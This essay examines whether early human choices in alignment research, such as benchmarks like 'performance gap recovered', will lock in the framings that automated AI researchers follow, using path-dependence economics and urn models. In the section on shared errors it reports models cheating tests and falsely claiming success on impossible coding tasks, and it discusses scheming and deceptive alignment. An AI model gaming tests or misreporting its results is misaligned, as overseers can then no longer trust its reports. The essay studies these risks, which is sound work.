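# Whether early human choices in AI alignment will steer later automated research

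## What path dependence means and how it could reach automated research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, including choosing the problems, writing the papers, building the benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score) and releasing the code. AI agents now do a growing share of the experiments, and they start from that earlier work. Nobody has yet observed how this will turn out, so it is an open question whether the early human choices will decide what the agents study and find, and whether automation will magnify early mistakes or correct them.

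A research agenda is a chosen problem together with the methods and measures that researchers think right for it. A framing is the way they state the problem, including what counts as a solution. A framing can settle a good deal in advance, as one current agenda shows. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and since they cannot run that experiment yet, researchers study a stand-in, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model teaches a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a report from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a score for this, the "performance gap recovered". Write w for the weak teacher's performance, s for the best the strong model could do, and m for what the strong model does after the weak one has taught it. Then

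PGR = (m − w) / (s − w)

A score of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher, and 1 means that it reached its full potential. The framing assumes at least that a small model resembles a human supervisor in the ways that matter, and that closing this gap is a large part of what good supervision requires. A researcher who adopts the score makes both assumptions, whether or not she thinks about them.

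An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each agent one failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy (an AI system's tendency to agree with what its user seems to believe or want). In each cycle, the agent searches the literature, proposes a training method and the data for it, trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip, and checks the result against several safety benchmarks. It keeps the changes that raise the scores and repeats the cycle, a procedure called hill-climbing. In the weak-to-strong project, nine agents worked in parallel. Each had a private workspace, code storage, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a remote server that returned a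 PGR score for every idea it submitted. People chose the problem, the models, the score and a rough starting direction for each agent, and the agents decided the rest.

### The keyboard

Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on early choices. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which long-past events, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example, now a standard one, was the typewriter. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent in 1867 on a machine whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

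QWERTY had only a small head start. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars didn't need the arrangement, and one competing layout, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY, and over the next decade the makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

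In between, touch typing developed on Remington's layout. David identified three features of the trade that then mattered. First, a typewriter was worth little without a typist trained on its layout. Second, each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY training more worthwhile, which economists call increasing returns. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could move the keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

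Lock-in is the extreme form of path dependence, where leaving an inferior path has become too costly or too unlikely. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) uses the word more neutrally, for a system that has entered a stable state, which may be a good one, and cannot leave it without an outside shock. The paper defines a process as path dependent if the long-run probabilities of its outcomes depend on its history. In an ergodic process, by contrast, those probabilities are the same wherever the process began.

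### Lasting, and lasting by accident

A research focus can last without path dependence. If researchers keep working on deception in language models because it is a serious failure, and would have arrived at it from any starting point, then their early history does not explain that focus. Vergne's *Chance and necessity revisited* sets two conditions for path dependence. The first is contingency, meaning that another path was really open and chance had some part in the choice. The second is a self-reinforcing mechanism that afterwards makes the alternatives less attractive. The cause that starts the path must also be different from the cause that sustains it. If QWERTY had served its first buyers better than any other layout before the feedback began, its success would not count as path dependence on Vergne's account, because it would have been the best keyboard from the start.

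This makes evidence about alignment hard to interpret. If a survey found AI agents working on the same topics as the people before them, that would be equally consistent with path dependence and with good judgment by both groups. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the agents would have worked on if people had started with different topics. Researchers can test that in an experiment, but can seldom learn it from history.

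Nor is every real case of path dependence a mistake. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sorted the cases into three degrees and illustrated them with two formats for home video, VHS and Beta. In first-degree path dependence the accident does no harm: the formats are equally good, people need to share tapes, and it happens to be VHS that wins. In the second degree the outcome is regrettable, but nobody could have known. Beta proves better only after buyers have made a sensible choice on the information they had. The third degree is the avoidable error, where someone had or could have had the relevant knowledge and a feasible arrangement would have led to the better result. Most buyers might have preferred Beta, say, with each unaware that the others did. (In the economists' reading of the actual history, VHS won because its larger cassette allowed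 longer recordings, which people wanted.)

QWERTY probably does not reach the third degree. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, cites a later estimate that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives, but accepts that switching would cost more than it gained. His stronger example is the small coal wagons that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. According to figures he reports, modern wagons and matching equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But regulation protected the collieries and others who owned the old wagons, and a railway would have saved little until a large proportion of them had been replaced. That happened only after the state nationalized both railways and collieries. Puffert is unsure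 whether even this case reaches the third degree, because nobody has worked out whether changing the rules earlier would have been worthwhile.

In alignment, a benchmark that measures the wrong thing for reasons nobody could have foreseen would be a second-degree misfortune. Having thousands of agents optimize for it after its faults are widely known, when a better one is available, would be a third-degree error, the kind most clearly worth preventing. This classification shouldn't be relied on too heavily, though. David objected that the degrees grade outcomes and ignore the process, and that the difficulty of escaping a bad path may itself have been avoidable at the start. His objection is a strong one here, because people who hand research to AI agents can't know which of their framings are wrong, only that some probably are and that changing them will probably be easier before the agents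 have built on them.

### Four channels

Training text is the most diffuse channel through which early human choices could reach an automated researcher. Language models learn from existing text, including the alignment papers, posts and code that people have written. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of the work one would want an AI to produce and few experts to give feedback. With so few examples, each one presumably has more influence on the model, as do the habits of the small group that wrote them.

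Early choices could also reach automated research through the literature that agents look up while they work. Chen and colleagues built agents that search it before they propose anything. A search can only return what somebody wrote down, so an idea that failed in 2023 may look untried if nobody reported the failure.

People also assign agents research directions and scores to improve. In the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic suggested that one agent use interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) and that another reweight the training data. These suggestions were deliberately vague, and the agents could depart from them. Departing from a score is harder, because hill-climbing keeps only changes that raise it.

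The last channel is tools and hardware. It most resembles the typewriter example, because a research idea needs suitable equipment, just as a typist does. When the limit is 30 minutes on one chip, a method that needs a week of training or a much larger model cannot win, however good it is.

The channels differ in how easily people can reverse a choice. Rewriting an instruction takes a minute, while changing what a model learned in training takes another round of training, and a stock of chips may stay in use for years. Influence through these channels becomes path dependence only if it also involves Vergne's self-reinforcing mechanism. The most likely mechanism is a loop in which agents write papers and code, later agents train on that output or look it up, and its framings become more influential with every round. An early human choice could then keep shaping research long after AI systems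 had written most of the literature.

### Problems with a score and problems without one

An outcome-gradable problem is a research problem whose results a program can score automatically, such as reducing a model's rate of deception on a public benchmark. A hard-to-grade problem needs someone to judge whether the work is good. Chen and colleagues give two examples: scalable oversight, which is the supervision of systems whose work people cannot fully check, and getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not report. Carlsmith uses a finer scale. It runs from "number-go-up" research, where the test is whether a metric improved, through normal science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is right, to conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He finds humanity's record of agreement and clear progress much weaker in conceptual research.

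The effect of early choices may well depend on how well the results can be scored. If there is a score, the agent can see that an inherited method does poorly and has a reason to drop it. Without one, the agent's idea of good research comes largely from the same literature as the poor method, and the person checking the work often learned from that literature too.

Scoring agents' work does not fully protect against path dependence, because somebody chose the score. An agent can learn from a low PGR that its method is bad, but it cannot learn from any PGR whether weak-to-strong supervision is a good stand-in for human oversight. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research for this sort of reason, although in practice benchmark design is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. Convenience also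 affects which problems people choose. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure, and says that most alignment problems are not nearly so neat. If others choose the same way, agents will accumulate results on the gradable problems first, and the literature will shift toward those problems regardless of their importance.

### Research automation in late 2026

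By December 2026 AI systems could carry out long stretches of technical research, but they were weaker at deciding what was worth doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities AI research draws on were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and the November update, which added much longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Models did worse on the update's tasks that required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed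 evaluations useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a separate METR study, which estimated that capability progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the gain to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In alignment research, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes agents that improved benchmark scores for all ten kinds of failure that people had chosen for them to work on.

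### Amplification or correction

One prediction is that automated research will amplify early human choices. Agents that learned from the same literature and optimize for the same scores would produce in months what would have taken people decades. Nearly all of this work would stay within the framings they inherited, and its volume would make the alternatives look less serious. If this is right, groups of agents that start from different papers or research directions would reach different results, and more time and computing power would not make them converge. Topics that people neglected in the 2020s would stay neglected, and agents would keep building on flawed results after someone had refuted them.

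The rival prediction is that automated research will correct for early human choices. People kept to a few agendas partly because they had no time to test the others, and automated labor removes that limit. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste and succeed in directions that skilled researchers would have given up on. The starting point should then matter less the longer the agents work, which would make the research an ergodic process in David's sense. Agents with different starts should converge, abandon inherited benchmarks that prove misleading, and gradually move away from the topics that dominate the human literature.

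Convergence by itself would be weak evidence, since copies of one model may agree simply because they learned from the same text. The findings they converge on would also have to hold up under tests the agents had not been optimizing for. The two predictions could both come true, if automated research corrects methods on outcome-gradable problems and amplifies framings on the rest. Correction also has a deadline, which it did not have in the case of the keyboard. Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research because people may need a great deal of it done quickly, before AI systems become much more capable, so a field that corrected its early mistakes only after that point would have done so too late.

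## Expert arguments that human agendas will or will not steer AI researchers

People who expect very capable AI within a few years often conclude that slow research is wasted effort because nobody will finish it in time. Nesov (2025) disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. The three-paragraph post and its replies on the forum LessWrong cover much of what experts have argued about whether human agendas will steer AI researchers.

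### Handing over unfinished work

Nesov argues that once AI systems can do alignment research, somebody will have to decide what they work on. People can hand over only directions that someone has already described clearly enough, and even incomplete human research changes which directions qualify. An agenda that people could not make practical for decades may therefore still be useful, because they can put it in a prompt and ask an AI to continue. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what matters. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct an AI along it and judge whether it deserves the effort. Nesov concludes that researchers should get as far as they can before AI takes over the research, above all in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it reasons and decides. The argument is weaker for interpretability,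 which may well have uses soon anyway.

Part of this argument is easy to test. If it is right, agents given an unfinished agenda should do different work from agents without one, and still do so after a long run. If they soon drop the agenda, or if the other agents arrive at the same questions unaided, then writing it made no difference. It is harder to test whether humans choose a better direction than the AI would have. Assuming that they do was reasonable in April 2025, and METR's finding that models are weakest on tasks requiring judgment suggests it still is, but the assumption gets weaker as models improve.

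The commenter Mis-Understandings pointed out that Nesov's argument also assumes that approaches that are fruitful for people are fruitful for AI systems. The most productive directions for an AI might be ones no person would think of. People may also want to keep some topics for themselves, such as how to hide information from an AI, or work so hard to judge that they would need to trust whoever did it. David Manheim replied that these topics were still worth investigating with AI, even if the bar for trusting the results was higher.

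### Who decides what the agents work on

An agenda has no effect unless somebody runs agents on it. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, expects the leaders of the AI companies, or AI agents they defer to, to make that decision. If the leaders don't respect a direction, their agents will probably never pursue it, and the human work on it will be wasted. Jurkovic advises researchers to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. An unpopular direction still has some chance, because the agents might see its value themselves and persuade the leaders to give it computing power. If Jurkovic is right, though, the human choices that steer automated research will mostly be those already popular inside a few companies.

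John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the theory of agency and abstraction, thinks this picture is entirely wrong. He argues that no company has kept the best models to itself for long, and that as long as one company keeps selling access, outsiders can use a nearly state-of-the-art model to pursue any agenda they like, provided they have the skill to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power and will keep more of it for their own research once AI can do that research. For Teixeira, alignment has to stay ahead of capabilities research (work on making AI systems more able), so an outside project could succeed and still be too late. Wentworth replied that at least five companies have plenty of computing power and only one of them needs to sell access. He also doubts that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research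 back. Thane Ruthenis took a middle position, arguing that companies may stop offering their best models to the public once these are too useful for cyberattacks, or once using them in-house is more profitable. If progress speeds up, a 90-day lag could mean a gap like that between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Most of this disagreement is about facts, and events will settle it. The agents that Chen and colleagues built needed little hardware for their training runs, so Wentworth's doubt about computing power looks reasonable for gradable problems, though running the agents themselves also takes computing power. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* contains evidence for both sides. Resolution is an alignment research organization outside the big AI companies, and it wants the money to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with them. Of the grant, $52 million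 depends on hiring success and computing needs. Outsiders can evidently raise large sums for their own agendas, but they would hardly need so much if public access to models were enough.

Everyone in this exchange assumes that somebody will automate alignment research on a large scale. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* questions whether the companies will. It argues that although Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have plans that rely on this automation, they may not commit the resources when the time comes. Anthropic's 2026 experiments show that at least one company has started, but not how much it will eventually commit. If the companies don't follow through, human agendas could continue to dominate the field simply because people would still be doing most of the work.

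### When the agenda is wrong

Charbel-Raphaël, also replying to Nesov, asked how sure anyone is that agent foundations research is heading in the right direction. If it is fundamentally flawed, giving it to future AI systems could do harm by entrenching bad ideas. It might be better to give them less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. Charbel-Raphaël also objected that deep theory takes time away from work on current systems or policy, and estimated, without showing a calculation, that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful.

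For a bad idea to become entrenched, agents must adopt it and fail to notice its flaws. Completing a theory and questioning it are different skills, and people will probably reward the first much more often, so an agent that can complete an unfinished theory may still miss the flaw in it. But Charbel-Raphaël gives no reason why capable agents would miss the flaw, so the objection describes only a possibility. Researchers could test it by giving agents agendas with known flaws and counting how often the agents object.

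According to Wentworth, such a flaw might survive because the people in charge may be unable to see it. In *The Plan* (2025), an annual statement of research plans, Wentworth accepts that short timelines would mean outsourcing some of the work to AI, but argues that human understanding would probably remain the main bottleneck, because someone has to distinguish real progress from "slop", meaning work that looks fine on a quick reading but isn't. Wentworth therefore plans to keep working on foundations until very late.

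Early human research would also steer the agents through the people who review their work. Reviewers can recognize good results only if they understand them, and they will probably accept familiar kinds of work most easily. They could protect themselves by discounting everything that agents write, but then their beliefs would change little however much evidence the agents produced, and the early human view would still survive.

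This worry depends on people having to recognize good work for themselves. It would be much weaker if an experiment, a proof checker or a second AI they had reason to trust could do it for them. Proof checkers already do this for mathematics, although they can't verify that a theorem about agents describes the agents that matter.

### Errors that agents share

The most detailed pessimistic argument comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if AI agents do not deliberately sabotage the research, people could still deploy a misaligned system while sincerely believing it is safe. An automated research program has to produce what the paper calls an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Making that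 estimate involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

One such task is deciding how much a stand-in measure, such as an honesty test, reveals about what a system will do when the stakes are real. Another is adding up evidence. Suppose agents write ten papers that each suggest the next system is safe, and all ten rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail, and anyone who counted them as independent findings will be far too confident. A third task is steering a body of research, which means judging what is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues mention this task only in a footnote, though it bears most directly on research agendas.

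People make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the agents' mistakes will be ones nobody thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also write more than people can read carefully, and their later arguments may be beyond human understanding. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them less able to catch each other's. The paper cites high rates of bad behavior in models from early 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Testers caught all of these, so the figures show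 that such errors are common but not that people will miss them.

Errors could also spread through the scores that agents optimize. People invented the metric "performance gap recovered", but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design their own measures, with flaws that are harder to spot. All later work that optimizes for a flawed measure will inherit the flaw. Charbel-Raphaël's objection lacked this kind of mechanism. However, the original mistake need not be human. Later research might be unable to escape a choice that an agent made in the first months of automation.

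Other sciences recover from shared mistakes because experiments eventually contradict them, as they did with the luminiferous aether in physics. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on this, because people might not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until after they deploy the system. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, attributes this problem to a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. A company that wants an AI to make money can let it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and finally run a business. The risks of these tests are financial and legal. The direct test of alignment is to release a superintelligent system and see what happens, and the safe tests may not measure what people care about.

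Some of this can be measured, including whether agents' errors are more alike than people's. That similarity is central to the case made by Pfau, who co-wrote the paper. Pfau argues that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, and that a field running on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses this protection. The comparison may overstate the independence of human alignment researchers, who work in a small field where many people read the same forums and share the same assumptions. If models from different companies disagreed about as much as human research groups do, this part of the argument would fail. That result would not affect Pfau's further point that the whole workflow involves fuzzy judgments, including how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to report. Nobody can separate out those judgments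 and check only them.

The claim about feedback is harder to test. Griffin says it depends on how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's models, and on whether AI capabilities will grow smoothly or jump. If growth is smooth, each system should be a fair guide to the next, and ordinary trial and error might work. Past progress gives some evidence about whether growth will be smooth, but researchers can't directly test how well today's experiments apply to superhuman models until those models exist.

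### Using experiments to improve judgment

Carlsmith is more hopeful about conceptual research, because automated experiments could improve people's ability to judge it. If agents can do empirical alignment research as well as the best human experts, people could have them run huge numbers of experiments on methods of supervision, using questions with known answers. In one design, one AI argues for the true answer and another for a false one, and experimenters check whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject picks the right side. In another, they keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and check whether physicists from other specialties can reproduce those results with its help. For philosophy, where accepted answers are scarce, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find readers who miss them, and test which methods help those readers catch them.

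If this worked, it would help correct inherited framings. People could fairly consider alternatives they now ignore because they can't evaluate them. Carlsmith notes that some theoretical ideas, including deceptive alignment (an AI behaving well only to get through training), have already become easier to test as models improved.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such methods will be enough. Dividing a hard question into smaller ones leaves some that still need judgment, and no existing method recombines the answers well when their uncertainties are related. If researchers instead train AI systems on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, they cannot confirm that it did on tasks nobody can grade. Carlsmith concedes part of this, and doubts that a large team of laypeople could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided. The hopeful case also depends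 on AI systems not manipulating the evidence, and on having enough time to use the results.

The two sides are closer than they may seem, since Bowkis and colleagues propose several of the same experiments as Carlsmith, including tests on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen. They disagree mainly about how far a good result would carry over to questions without known answers. A bad result would be easier to interpret, because if no method helps people find planted mistakes, Carlsmith's approach would seem unworkable.

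A test with a known answer checks whether people can recover what experts already accept within their current framing. A supervision method that does well on such tests might therefore favor familiar framings over better ones that nobody has accepted yet.

### What argument leaves open

Many of these claims are compatible. Written agendas may steer agents, as Nesov expects, even if company leaders decide which agendas are used and some of those agendas are bad. Argument alone cannot show how much an agenda influences an agent, how long the effect lasts or how often agents reject a flawed starting point.

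Counting expert opinions will not help much either, because many of these people have a stake in the answer. Charbel-Raphaël suggested that the case for unfinished agendas might be motivated reasoning by researchers who have put work into theory. One could say something similar of Wentworth, who plans to continue the same foundational work. Irving and Pfau, who wrote the AI Security Institute's paper with two others, helped to found Resolution a month after the paper appeared. *Sequent*, the post by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues that launched the organization under its original name, argues that the AI companies' experimental programs are unlikely to provide confidence before someone trains a superintelligence. But people also choose their work because of what they believe, so a stake in the answer is weak evidence that someone is wrong.

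## Formal models of early leads and abundant labour

Given a rule for how each new research project picks its agenda, one can calculate how long an early lead will last. The result is only as reliable as the rule, but the calculation is useful because most people have poor intuitions about feedback, and some of the results are surprising.

The best-known model of this kind, in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), shows how random events can lock an economy into an inferior technology when each technology improves with use. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the first version of the paper, sets out the mechanism. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each sale makes a technology worth more to the next buyer, so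 a buyer who prefers A will still take B once B is far enough ahead. If either preference is worth five units of value and every earlier sale adds one, both kinds of buyer choose whichever technology leads by six sales, and from then on its lead only grows. Until then the lead rises and falls at random, but it eventually reaches six, after 36 buyers on average.

In Arthur's model, buyers are rational and know exactly what each technology offers when they buy. They can still collectively settle on the worse one, and their preferences alone aren't enough to predict which will win. A small subsidy can tip the market early on but has no effect once everyone is buying the same technology. If the benefits of popularity level off, both technologies can survive. An AI agent choosing the research agenda with the best code, baselines and earlier results for its next project is in much the same position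 as these buyers. A more intelligent agent would not necessarily choose differently, because the popular agenda may be the best choice for that one project.

### Eight projects against two

The Pólya urn is a simpler and milder model of the same feedback. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, calls urns of this type the simplest model of the rich getting richer. Suppose each ball is a project, each color is an agenda, and the urn starts with eight red balls and two black ones. To add a project, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same color. The probability that a new project joins an agenda therefore equals that agenda's current share of projects.

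The first new ball is red with probability 0.8, which raises the red share to 9/11. Otherwise it is black, and the red share falls to 8/11. The expected share is 0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 0.8, the same as at the start. The same calculation works at every later step, so the expected share stays at 80 percent whether ten or ten million more projects follow.

In a single field, the larger agenda's share wanders from 80 percent at first and then settles near a random value. Mailler explains that this value follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. For 8 and 2, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points. The smaller agenda ends up larger with probability 10/512, about 2 percent, the same as the chance of at least eight heads in nine tosses of a fair coin. If the field already has 80 projects against 20, the shares are the same but the chance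 of a reversal is below one in a billion. Accidents matter while there are few balls because each new one shifts the shares noticeably.

The 8 to 2 split may itself have been an accident. If an urn starts with one ball of each color, all nine possible splits are equally likely by the time it holds ten balls, so a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 comes up four times in nine. Mailler also describes a process in which an agenda's fixed appeal is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every project joins that agenda with that probability, whatever other projects do. This process produces histories with exactly the same statistics as the urn's.

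*Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for every model in which talent explains success, there is a path-dependent model that makes the same predictions about the record over time, and vice versa. So even someone with a complete record of how alignment's agendas grew might be unable to tell whether researchers had chosen them on merit or followed each other.

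### Volume and selection

Some researchers ignore popularity. Suppose that a fraction e of new projects choose between the two agendas by tossing a coin, while the rest still follow the current shares. When there are n projects, the next one multiplies the expected gap between the larger agenda's share and an even split by 1 − e/(n + 1). Over many projects, the gap shrinks roughly as n to the power −e:

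gap at n projects ≈ starting gap × (n / starting number)^(−e)

With e = 0.1, growth from 10 to 10,000 projects only halves the gap from an even split, from 30 points to 15, so an expected share of 80 percent falls to 65. The share would fall to 55 percent only after about 600 million projects. If coin tosses decided half the projects, it would fall to 51 percent by 10,000 projects.

In the very long run, the starting point stops mattering. Mailler describes a similar mixed urn that approaches the same shares whether it starts with one ball of each color or with a million red balls and one black. In David's terms the process is ergodic, but convergence may be far too slow to help.

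Coin-tossing moves the agendas toward an even split, which helps only if the smaller agenda deserves more work. It draws projects away from the larger agenda even when that one is better. Suppose instead that the same fraction of projects choose by results, and that results favor the better agenda 90 percent of the time. The better agenda's expected share then moves toward 90 percent wherever it began. If it starts at 20 percent and one project in ten chooses by results, it reaches 55 percent by the time there are 10,000 projects. If half choose by results, it reaches about 88 percent. Projects that follow the existing shares contribute nothing to this correction, however many there are, because copying a choice adds no information about which agenda is better.

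The same arithmetic applies to a misleading benchmark. If scores favor the worse agenda 60 percent of the time, additional projects make the field worse by moving that agenda's expected share toward 60 percent, even if the better agenda began far ahead.

All this assumes that agendas attract projects in exact proportion to their size. If the attraction depends on the square of an agenda's size, eight projects against two become odds of 64 to 4, and the next project joins the larger agenda 94 percent of the time. Eventually one agenda, usually the early leader, takes every new project, much as in Arthur's market. Having one project in ten choose by coin toss no longer restores the balance, and a field that starts at 80 percent will typically settle near 95 percent and stay there. If the attraction is weaker than proportional, say with the square root of size, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the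 shares drift back toward even. The strength of this attraction matters far more to the fate of early choices than the number of projects does. A general urn model covers all these cases, and Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovskii discovered it independently of two earlier groups, according to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025).

### Many agents at once

Anthropic's suggestion that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste is correct in its simplest form. Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a 2 percent chance of departing from the usual method. The probability that at least one of 200 attempts does so is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. For five people making one attempt each, it is about 10 percent.

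But AI agents are unlikely to be independent, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. If n agents make errors of equal size on average, and r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, then averaging their judgments gives as much information as this number of independent agents would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 1,000 agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones. A million agents also provide about as much as ten, because the formula approaches 1/r as the number of agents grows.

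| Correlation r | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

People's errors are also correlated, so the comparison with human research depends on both correlations. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.05 would provide as much information as about 17 independent people, which is more than the thousand agents would provide at 0.1. Reducing the agents' correlation to 0.01, perhaps by using models from several companies, would help more than adding any number of copies.

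The formula applies to pooled judgments, such as whether a safety method works. A search needs only one success, but correlation lowers the chance of that too. The 2 percent might be an average over problems, with agents leaving the usual method fairly often on a few and almost never on the rest. If the rate varies across problems according to a Beta distribution, and attempts on the same problem have a correlation of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts leaves the usual method falls from 98 percent to about 44 percent. Raising it back to 98 percent would take tens of billions of attempts.

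The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate a correlation. They warn that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, which this formula would miss.

Starting many agents at once also makes the split between agendas more predictable. Suppose 1,000 agents read a literature of eight projects against two, and all choose an agenda before any reports a result. About 800 will join the larger one. The expected share is still 80 percent, but its standard deviation is little more than one percentage point, compared with 12 in the urn model, and the smaller agenda has practically no chance of overtaking. When projects start one after another, accidents and, more usefully, results can change later choices. Letting agents share findings as they work restores some of this influence, but may also make the agents more alike. Models of communication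 among scientists explore this trade-off.

### Whether computing power limits the search

An unusual idea makes a difference only after somebody tests it, and tests in AI research use computing power. In 2025 and 2026, economists and AI researchers debated how much the need for computing power would limit automated research. They mainly asked whether AI systems that improve AI software could cause an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of progress into months, without more hardware. The debate matters for alignment because the answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

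Economists measure how easily labor can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers can keep making up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better. When it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that maximum assuming labor and computing power have equal weight. If σ is 0.7, as one study estimated for American manufacturing, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. If σ is 0.83, the limit is about thirtyfold.

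Forethought considers these limits too low. Factory data cover the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones, and an AI company can learn from smaller experiments in ways a washing-machine factory can't. Forethought also argues that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so for a decade companies have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest scale. If those experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. Even so, Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at only 10 to 40 percent.

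Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what AI companies bought as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their data covered 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated total research computing as the input, σ was 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace chips. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the largest scale, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which input is used. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

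Later work has not resolved this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only the computing power that runs the automated researchers and leaves experiments for future research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose a direct test: giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

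The answer affects how much influence early choices have, because it determines how many tests people can run. If there is enough computing power for many tests, agents can try an odd idea without persuading anyone that it is promising. If tests are scarce, somebody has to choose among the 200 attempts in advance, and will probably rely on the existing literature. A shortage of computing power would therefore slow research and strengthen the influence of the earliest work.

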